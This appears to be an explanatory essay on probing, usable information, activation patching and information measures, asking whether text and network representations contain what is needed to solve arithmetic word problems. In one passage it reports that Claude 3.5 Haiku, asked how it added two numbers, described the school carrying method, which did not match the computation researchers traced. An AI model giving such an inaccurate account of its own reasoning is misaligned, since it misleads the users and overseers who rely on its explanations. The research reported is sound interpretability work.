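If half of the marked numbers are needed, this comes to 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The mutual information between the text X and the label is the amount of uncertainty that the text removes:

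I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. In a well-posed problem, the text determines which numbers matter, so H(Y | X) is zero and the text contains the full bit of information about Y.

A layer's representation is the result of a calculation on the text. Anyone who has the text could do the same calculation, so the result can't be more informative than the text. This is the data-processing inequality. For any function t,

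I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the representations of a sentence hold exactly as much information as the sentence. The proof assumes only that no two sentences produce the same representations, which is very likely when each representation is a long list of numbers. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its representations and work out everything else from the sentence. The proof concerns BERT, an early language model, but the argument should also apply to a network with random parameters. So we can't use mutual information to distinguish a layer that has picked out the oven temperature from one that has only passed the words along.

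### Limiting the reader

The proof relies on a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a chosen family V of limited ones. One such family is the linear readers, which multiply each number in their input by a weight and add up the results. The uncertainty for a family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can achieve:

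H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x), over all readers f in V

Here f(y | x) is the probability that a reader gives to the right label after seeing x. This is the same cross-entropy loss that language models are trained on, measured in bits. Usable information is the reduction in this loss that the input makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require readers to be able to ignore their input.

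Some invented figures for the marked numbers show how this works:

| What a linear reader sees | Lowest average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | none |
| The raw words | 0.95 bits | 0.05 bits |
| A middle layer | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits |

A reader would get a loss of 0.95 bits by always giving the right label a probability of about 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, and a loss of 0.1 bits by always giving it about 93%. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, assuming that the layer hasn't lost any information.

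The raw words help so little because whether a number is needed depends on a combination of facts. Suppose the stories use only two units, rolls and degrees, and a number is needed if its unit matches the one in the question. Let u be 1 if the marked number counts degrees and 0 if it counts rolls, and define q the same way for the unit in the question. A linear reader calculates a × u + b × q + c and classifies the number as needed if the result is positive.

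When the units match, the result has to be positive, so c > 0 and a + b + c > 0. When they don't match, it has to be negative, so a + c < 0 and b + c < 0. Adding the first pair gives a + b + 2c > 0 and adding the second gives a + b + 2c < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

If a layer compares the two units and stores the result as a single number, the same reader needs only one weight. The layer has done a step that the reader could not do, although it has added no information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message helps a limited reader in the same way. Roy and Roth's solver had a hand-designed feature for comparing the units.

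*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which shows how much a layer offers beyond the words. In the invented example, a reader with both the words and the layer could ignore the words and still have a loss of at most 0.1 bits. The layer therefore adds at least 0.85 bits to what the reader can get from the words alone.

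Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for inputs with thousands of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, provided the family of readers is not too flexible, since an overly flexible family can fit chance patterns in the data.

### Did the probe do the work?

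Researchers train a probe, which is a limited reader, to predict a property from a network's representation while keeping the network's parameters fixed. If the probe does well on new examples, the representation may make the property easy to read, or the probe may have learned to compute it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking a probe with a control task, which gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. For the marked numbers, one could toss a coin for each number and, if the coin for 220 comes up heads, label 220 "needed" in every story. Nothing in a story helps to predict the coin toss, so a probe that gets the labels right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

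They tested this on part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, using representations from a language model called ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but was much better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

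Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, are still a standard check, but they can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, presents them as a baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They question the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because a representation that makes each word easy to identify will also make random labels easier to memorise.

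### The case for a stronger probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that a probe should estimate mutual information, and any probe q gives a lower limit on it:

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

R is the representation and H_q is the probe's average loss. A probe with a lower loss brings the limit closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view, finding a property in the representation is the same as learning to work it out from the representation, and there is no reason to penalise memorisation, since people learn words partly by memorising them.

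The argument is valid, but it leads back to the result that a representation contains as much information as its text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation. They recommend studying how easily a reader can extract the information, and they mention Xu and colleagues' work as a possible first attempt to define that ease.

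The right probe therefore depends on the claim being tested. The strongest available probe is best for checking whether a layer has lost the oven temperature, but checking whether the network has worked out that the temperature is irrelevant requires a probe too weak to work that out from the words. A linear probe is a sensible choice for the second test, though it can miss information that the network's later, nonlinear layers may be able to use.

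Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid having to choose one size of probe. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and they calculate how many bits she must send him. In one version, Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them train a probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, and train again on everything sent so far:

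total bits = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

The first block has t₁ labels, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 marked numbers and Alice sends the first 100 labels for 1 bit each. If a probe trained on the middle layer then has an average loss of 0.2 bits on the other 900, the full code is 100 + 180 = 280 bits long. If a probe trained on the raw words has an average loss of 0.97 bits, the code is 973 bits long. A short code means that the probe could learn the property from few examples.

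On ELMo's first layer, a neural probe got 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of random ones right, a difference that looks small. But the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (173 kilobits against 302). Code length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe.

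### A network trained only on invented problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used probes to study how a network solves word problems. Because nobody can list every problem in a web corpus, they trained a network from scratch on problems generated by a program. The network has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and its design is that of the smallest GPT-2 except for a newer way of encoding word positions.

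Each problem in the iGSM dataset defines some quantities in terms of others. In one of the easier examples, a dance studio has 17 school daypacks, a film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Another sentence gives the number of school daypacks in each film studio. The question is how many backpacks Central High has.

The solver has to treat daypacks and messenger backpacks as kinds of backpack, add up the backpacks in each film studio, and multiply by the number of studios. As with the baker's trays, no sentence states this last step. Two other sentences describe a different school and are irrelevant, and the program shuffles the sentences. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so after each operation only the remainder on division by 23 counts. Central High has 7 film studios, because 17 + 13 = 30 and the remainder is 7.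 The expected answer is 16.

Ye and colleagues divided the problems by the structure of their solutions, so that no structure in the test appeared in training. They also tested the networks on longer problems than those used in training. They trained one network on problems with up to 15 operations and tested it on problems with up to 23. They trained another on problems with up to 21 operations and tested it on problems with up to 32. There are at least 90 trillion possible structures with 21 operations, far too many for the network to store.

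The networks solved about 99% or more of new problems of the lengths used in training. The 12-layer network still solved about 84% of problems with 32 operations. A solution counted only if every step was right. The networks also nearly always wrote the shortest possible solution, without calculating any quantity that the answer didn't need.

To write such solutions, a network has to separate the needed quantities from the rest. Ye and colleagues tested for this at the end of the question, before the network started writing its solution. They added the name of a quantity to the input and trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict whether the answer depended on that quantity. The probe was right 99.6% of the time for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. It was much less accurate on a network with random parameters. This comparison is useful because such a network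 should also preserve the whole text.

Before the network had processed the question, another probe could predict with about 99% accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, even for quantities the solution would not need. As the network wrote its solution, other probes could identify which quantities it had already calculated, their values, and which ones it could calculate next.

In early layers, the needed quantities close to the question could be read most accurately, while those several steps away became readable only in later layers. The network seems to work backwards from the question, layer by layer. This is consistent with the benefit of depth on the longest problems, where a wide network with 4 layers solved 27.3% and a narrower one with 20 layers and about half as many parameters solved 87.4%.

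The probes' errors also matched the networks'. When Ye and colleagues chose a different question for each problem, the networks sometimes calculated unneeded quantities. The probes were right about these quantities less than half the time, although their accuracy on all quantities was around 90% or higher. So before the networks started to write, their representations had often wrongly marked these quantities as needed. This suggests that the networks use the same information as the probes but doesn't prove it, since one underlying mistake could cause both errors.

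The method leaves some doubt about when the network works out which quantities are needed, because the network processes the added name with all its layers and the probe includes a small trainable change to the input layer. The result shows that the network can work out whether a quantity is needed before it writes a solution, but not that it already had a complete list of the needed quantities when the question ended.

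### Seven children with twenty cookies each

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, argues that these experiments are almost entirely irrelevant to how language models handle real word problems. Davis complains that the sentences are gibberish and all have the same form. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies between them. Davis is also unimpressed by the 7 billion solution structures with 15 operations, because four or five choices per operation are enough to produce that many, and ordinary English offers far more choices.

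Davis does not regard the network as a language model, because its training text had a vocabulary of a few hundred words and about half a dozen kinds of sentence. Davis is also not surprised that the network records dependencies between quantities that the solution doesn't need. The network was trained to predict the next token anywhere in the text, and those dependencies probably help with that.

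The strongest objection is that the baker problem depends on common sense more than iGSM problems do. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out stories that depend on facts such as that a burning candle gets shorter, and they spelled out most of the relationships in each problem.

Davis accepts that the networks write the shortest solutions and calls this result rather interesting, but thinks the finding about needed quantities follows from it and adds nothing. It doesn't seem to follow, because a network can begin a shortest solution by finding only one quantity that is both needed and ready to calculate, and could choose the rest as it goes along. The probes provide evidence that the network can identify nearly all the needed quantities at the start.

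Ye and colleagues' result shows that a network can learn which quantities are needed by predicting the text of worked solutions, even though nobody labelled those quantities during training, and that this information can be easy to read from its representation. Davis concedes that a large language model might be able to do what this network can do. The result does not establish whether ordinary web text, which has far fewer worked solutions per page, has the same effect.

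### Changing the representation

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the representation and see whether the answer changes. In the most common method, activation patching, they run the model on two problems, copy the representation from one layer in the first run, and put it in the same place in the second run.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) copied a layer's representation from one short word problem to another in Llama 3 8B, which had to answer without written steps. In one test, the first problem calls for 5 + 3 and the second for 11 − 7. If the representation copied from the first problem contains only the operation, the model should add the second problem's numbers and get 18. If it also contains the numbers, the model should get 8.

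Both effects appeared, at different depths. Copying layer 13 or 14 made the answer 18 more likely. From layer 15, the effect shifted towards 8, and by layer 18 the model had nearly everything it needed to answer 8. The arithmetic operation therefore seems to arrive earlier than the numbers at the place where the model produces its answer.

In a second test, the first problem used letters instead of numbers, and its answer was x − y. When Cheng and colleagues copied its representation into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2. The letters could not have supplied the 2, so the copied representation must have carried subtraction in a form the model could apply to other numbers. The effect was nearly the same when the two stories were worded quite differently. This kind of information distinguishes "gives away" from "gets back" in the baker's story.

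Cheng and colleagues also measured how much written steps help with each part of the task. Written steps raised accuracy on GSM8K by 62.8 percentage points, averaged over four models. When the models only had to write the right expression for a problem with letters in place of numbers, the gain was 6.7 points. Written steps seem to help mainly with the arithmetic, at least for these models.

The patching experiments cover only problems with one or two operations. On the full symbolic version of GSM8K, Llama 3 8B wrote the right expression for 45.7% of problems. A model can have a reusable representation of subtraction and still fail to find the right calculation for a longer word problem.

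### An irrelevant clause inside a model

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extended this work to longer problems, using the templates that Mirzadeh and colleagues had made from GSM8K. They probed the representation in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, just before the model gives its answer. They tested the probes on templates that were not used to train them.

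| Layer | Change in the representation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Names and other story words stop being readable | Probe accuracy falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
| 36 | A plan of the operations is in place | Patching |
| 40 | The numbers for the calculation become readable | Probe accuracy rises from chance to 77% |
| 80 | The final answer is readable | Probe accuracy reaches 93% |

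Probes could not establish the second stage, because the same calculation can be written in many ways and there is no single correct plan to use as a label. Qu and Gomes therefore compared pairs of problems that were alike except that one needed an extra step. They gave the longer problem a worked solution that left this step out. Then they replaced the representation at the end of the solution with the one from the shorter problem and measured how ready the model was to answer:

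effect = (patched − longer) / (shorter − longer)

Each term is the log-probability of the marker that comes before an answer. An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means the model behaved as it would with the shorter problem. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36, so by layer 36 the representation evidently contained information about whether the written steps were enough.

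Qu and Gomes used the same methods to find out why irrelevant clauses, like the one about smaller kiwis, cause errors. They traced the failures to the planning stage and to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, while others pushed against it. Strengthening the heads that pushed against it corrected about half of the failures. Disabling either group made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solved.

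This is strong evidence that the model uses these heads to plan, and it changes how to interpret the failures. In about half of them, the model already had the information it needed to reject the wrong plan, but other signals outweighed it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken the failures as a sign that models only imitate patterns.

The stages may be less distinct in other networks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examined a small GPT-2 fine-tuned to add three numbers. Swapping parts of its representations revealed a gradual transition from layer 5 to layer 11, with no clear point where the model had added two of the numbers but not yet the third.

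Even a single addition can involve several calculations at once. In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the calculation they had traced.

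The part of the network that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one such text, a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the next token was the year, 1995. When the researchers made the network act as if both numbers ended in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The network was therefore using the same part for citations as for sums. The researchers did not explain how it recognises that a citation calls for addition, and this step is what makes word problems hard. Anthropic cautions that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

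All these models had later training, so the experiments can't establish that web text taught them the information they use.

### Present but not used

A representation can also contain the information a task needs when the model gets the answer wrong. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, let a model write out its steps and saved its representation at every token. Then they gave it the same question, told it to answer directly, and inserted the saved representations one at a time. Some of these produced the right answer even when the written steps had ended in a wrong one.

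On average across 25 tasks, about 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's representations did this. A linear probe could distinguish them from the others on questions not used to train it. Mehrafarin and Konstas combined the successful and unsuccessful representations from each question to calculate an adjustment for that question. These adjustments raised the model's average accuracy without a written chain of thought from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote one.

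Mehrafarin and Konstas used the right answers to decide which representations were successful. On GSM8K, the model wrote an average of 179 tokens per question, so it had many chances to hit the right answer. Some successes on yes-or-no questions must be luck. Luck is less likely when the answer is a number, but a representation from late in the chain may carry an answer that the model has already worked out. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the adjustments over a whole task, accuracy returned to 46%. The experiment therefore shows that a representation leading to the right answer often exists, but not that the model could find it without help.

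### Five checks

A claim that a representation contains what is needed to solve a word problem is more convincing if it passes five checks, though failing one rarely disproves it.

1. **A simple reader can find it.** If a linear probe fails, the property is not laid out in a way that a linear reader can use. It may still be there. Qu and Gomes's probes found nothing significant at layer 36, where patching then located the plan of operations.

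2. **The probe does better than a control.** If it does equally well on random labels or on a network with random parameters, its success is no evidence that training made the property easier to read. That doesn't prove the property is missing, since a flexible probe can do well on everything. A simpler probe or a measure of code length may still reveal a difference.

3. **The result holds for new structures.** A probe that fails on unfamiliar kinds of story may have learned a shortcut, such as that numbers followed by "degrees" never matter. Alternatively, the model may represent the same property differently in different kinds of problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for Llama worked well within each arithmetic task, but those trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on other kinds of reasoning.

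4. **The model uses it.** If changing the representation leaves the answer the same, the model did not depend on that information in that place. It may have another copy elsewhere, or the change may have been too small. A change in the answer is better evidence, but a large edit can also disrupt the model in ways that have nothing to do with the property.

5. **It is enough for the task with few labelled examples.** Here a simple reader has to choose the whole calculation after training on a small number of solved problems. If it fails, something may be missing. A layer could mark 220 as irrelevant without representing that 4 trays of 15 rolls call for multiplication. But the reader may also just need more examples, and testing it with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of them would help to tell the difference. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on problems from the same generator as the network's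 own training text, so their results don't reveal how few would have been enough.

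## What it means for text to contain the information

Probes and patching can show that a network has the information needed to solve a word problem. Showing that the training text contains that information also requires an account of what text can contain. One well-known argument holds that text alone could never be enough.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to get across:

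M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (expression e, intent i)

Understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i behind it. When a teacher asks how many rolls the baker has left, the intent concerns rolls, which are outside language even if the bakery is imaginary. A language model has many examples of e but none of i.

In their main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands, but over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

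The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back a compliment that B often used. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus can't give any useful help. Bender and Koller think more eavesdropping would not have helped, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

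A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. A language model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs and outputs. It then has to run a program. Bender and Koller consider this hopeless, because the code doesn't include instructions for executing it. Programmers often write tests into their code that list inputs with the expected outputs, and Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from those. But they add that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests.

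### Three plus five

Most of this is hard to test, but Bender and Koller make a prediction about arithmetic in an appendix to the paper. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other became a story. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

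The prediction failed the same year, when Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, got every two-digit addition in their test right. The few solved sums in its prompt could hardly have taught it to add. Maltoni and Ferrara (2024) trained a simple language model from scratch on addition and multiplication, and it learned both.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would not need this method.

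Bender and Koller's own remarks about Java suggest where the prediction went wrong. The web is full of sums printed with their results, and each one pairs an input with an output, as a programmer's test does. GPT-3 learned to do sums by learning to predict what comes after "equals", though nobody had equipped it to recognise sums or told it how to interpret them.

They also wrote that a system that has learned the meaning of a programming language can execute code in it. By that standard, a model that reliably works out 4 × 15 − 37 − 3 has learned what the expression means, though it may not have learned what a roll is.

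### The simplest rule that fits

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, blames the failed prediction on neglect of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations to others. Any collection of sums that omits 88 + 47 fits both the rule "add the two numbers" and the rule "add them, unless they are 88 and 47, in which case the answer is 6". A learner needs some preference between rules to choose one, and a preference for simple rules will lead it to choose addition.

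Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could only watch the lights in the sky but still developed good theories about them. The octopus might notice that some words on the cable come and go with the tides, and work from there towards understanding messages about the moon and the stars. Someone might call that cheating, because the octopus can feel the tides itself. Guerzhoy suggests that constants such as π might play a similar role in a conversation about mathematics.

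However, simplicity is an unreliable guide. Guerzhoy points out that Copernicus's first models predicted the planets less well than the best of the older, more complicated ones. A rule that is simple for a person may also not be simple for a network. The small network trained on sums without any zeros failed on 3 − 3, even though the obvious rule covers it.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) reply more formally in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, setting out when text can determine meaning and when it can't. They imagine a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Ordinary text provides a weaker form of this information, because people tend to write true statements, such as 2 + 6 = 8.

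If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always succeed. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. For each expression, it goes down the list to the first string with the same value and records that string's position. The expressions 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 both lead to "8", so they get the same position, and the learner can tell they are equal without being told what either refers to.

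With variables, the learner can fail. Suppose a language has a hidden number M and, for any n it chooses, the learner can ask whether the statement "n is less than M" is true. It tries 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M might be infinite, which would make the statement true for every n, or M might be 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M will always fit all the answers so far.

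The numbers in the baker's story are the easy case, since 15 is 15 in every story, while "the rest" and "how many are left" are the hard case because their values change from story to story. But the impossibility result applies only if the learner must be right in every context and M has no upper limit. If M were a whole number from 1 to 1,000, the learner could find it with ten questions that each halve the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code.

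### Meaning after the arithmetic

Arithmetic was probably a poor example for Bender and Koller to choose, because numbers are defined by their relations to one another, and text can show those relations directly. The same isn't true of physical things such as bread.

In 2023, Bender added a new thought experiment, set in the National Library of Thailand. A visitor who doesn't know Thai can read any book there, except those with pictures or with writing in other languages. A patient visitor could presumably put the Thai numerals in order by looking at page numbers, guess which word means "plus", and check the guess against the sums in schoolbooks. It is much harder to see how the visitor would find the word for bread. (The comparison flatters the network in one respect and not in another: the visitor can already count, but has far less time to read.)

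Bender has not changed position on the main claim. In slides, Bender (2024) accepts that the distribution of words gives clues to which words are similar in meaning, but denies that this amounts to anything like understanding. In a May 2024 talk, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) said that artificial agents have at best a limited capacity for communicative intent.

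Philosophers have replied by distinguishing linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts, from speaker meaning, which is what a particular person intends by it (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn either. But the point about intent mainly concerns speaker meaning, and the baker problem depends mostly on linguistic meaning. A solver needs to treat "gives away 3" as lowering the count by 3, whatever the writer had in mind.

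In their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it might be premature to rule out understanding in future models, and knew of no definitive reason to think it impossible. In *Language writ large*, Harnad flatly denies that ChatGPT understands, but adds that people don't understand how ChatGPT does what it does.

Bender and Koller say that if models learned to translate accurately after reading two languages separately, with no paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their thesis. They say the lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about solving word problems. Their claim about meaning could then still stand, but it would no longer predict which problems a model can solve, or bear on whether a corpus contains enough information to get the baker's 20.

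### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. This answers a different worry, that a model trained to imitate people can't learn more than they put on the page. The web probably has a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a reader who sees 8,633 first has to factor it to predict the 89.

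The same is true, though less clearly, of much other writing. The results section of a scientific paper records how an experiment turned out, so predicting it well would require anticipating the result. Someone may have spent hours on a paragraph that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation per token.

An answer key is a mild case of this. The author of the baker problem may have started from 20 and built a story around it. A model given the story and then "Answer:" can't predict 20 with any confidence unless it works out the calculation, so training rewards it for doing so even if the page shows no working.

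A critic replied under Yudkowsky's post that a task's difficulty reveals very little about what a learner with limited resources will learn from it, giving the example of people who try to predict lottery numbers. Yudkowsky answered that he was arguing only against the claim that imitation can't take a model beyond the text it imitates, and that he had already conceded in the post that GPT models won't factor large numbers.

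In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that produces sequences of eight symbols, in which the chance of each symbol depends on the one before. The program looks up these chances in a table but gives the model only part of that table. To predict the sequence, the model has to use the entries it was given and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The models' final loss matched the best that a predictor could achieve this way, so they had learned a method of estimation that the program never uses.

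In the other experiment, the missing information was much harder to recover. A row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, changed four times according to a fixed rule. The model saw the starting row with some cells hidden and had to predict the final row. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model had to consider every way of filling them in, which is 32 ways for five hidden cells and about a million for 20.

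Predicting text can therefore teach a model steps that the text omits, if finding them takes little enough computation. The baker's three steps seem to be near the limit for a large 2022 model that had to answer immediately. PaLM solved 12.5% of GSM8K this way.

### The pull of likely text

Training to predict text also affects how well a model uses what it has learned. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected models to do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

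A model's accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. When asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is common on the web, while the second has no particular use. A model that had learned multiplication and addition as general procedures should do both about equally well.

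In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On some tasks the effect now appeared in the number of tokens used rather than in accuracy. For example, the model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens.

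Current models would very probably make fewer mistakes on all these tasks. The results are still evidence against the simple view that a corpus either contains a method or doesn't. GPT-4 had evidently learned something about multiplying by a fraction and adding a number, but it applied this better in cases that people had written about more often.

### Two measures for a reader with unlimited time

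One way to compare the information in different texts is Shannon's entropy, which measures how unpredictable a source of text is. A random digit has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a page of 3,000 random digits has about 10,000 bits. If a program writes versions of the baker problem, choosing each of the four numbers that matter at random from 1 to 999, each problem has about 40 bits. Printing the working and the answer as well adds no entropy, because both follow from the numbers.

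Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single text instead of a source. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the text x and then stops:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x

The first 3,000 digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate them. A page of truly random digits almost certainly has no description much shorter than the page itself. For a page of baker problems, the program would need the wording of the story, the numbers for each problem and a few lines of arithmetic to produce the working. Those few lines are the method, so Kolmogorov complexity includes it. But the measure doesn't separate the method from the arbitrary numbers, and it is still far higher for the page of random digits.

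This measure also ignores how long the program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm make a short program, so by this measure the trained network contains hardly any more information than the rules and the algorithm. Yet nobody could work out good chess strategy just by reading the rules. In the same way, a page that states the axioms of arithmetic already contains every correct sum, but it doesn't much help a model that has to predict one.

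### Epiplexity

The measure that Finzi and colleagues propose is called epiplexity, and it limits the reader's computing time. Take all the programs P that can assign probabilities to a text X within a time limit T. Choose the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program and whatever the program fails to predict:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))]

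The epiplexity is the length of that program, |P*|. The remaining term, E[log₂ (1 / P*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the text that still looks random to a reader with that much time. E is the average over the texts the source could produce.

Suppose that a reader already has 1,000 problems and only has to predict their answers, which are spread evenly over 1,024 possible values. A crude program of 500 bits guesses at random, so each answer costs 10 bits. A better program of 2,000 bits works out every answer exactly. (The figures are invented.)

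| Situation | Total with guessing | Total with working out | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, enough time to work them out | 10,500 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0 |
| 1,000 problems, too little time | 10,500 bits | not possible | 500 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100 problems, enough time | 1,500 bits | 2,000 bits | 500 bits | 1,000 bits |

In all three rows, the problems determine the answers, so the Shannon entropy of the answers given the problems is zero. The last row differs from the one above it because the reader has time to work out the answers, but 100 examples are too few to justify the longer program.

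A good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no fast test can distinguish from random digits. Finzi and colleagues prove that this output has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy. An encrypted corpus looks much the same to a reader without the key. Its usable information would also be low for that reader, but usable information measures how well a reader can predict the text, not how much the reader had to learn to do so.

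### Reading a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each has absorbed. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss during training:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on an example when the model first meets it − loss on that example after training)

If the loss on five successive examples is 10, 6, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model has a loss of 2 bits on each, the estimate is 8 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 13 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time. It is small for random text, because the loss never falls, and for very repetitive text, because the loss falls at once.

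They demonstrated this with three rules for updating a row of cells, each short enough to write on one line. Networks learned to predict the first rule's results almost immediately and made no progress on the second's. On the third, the loss fell slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are nearly the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

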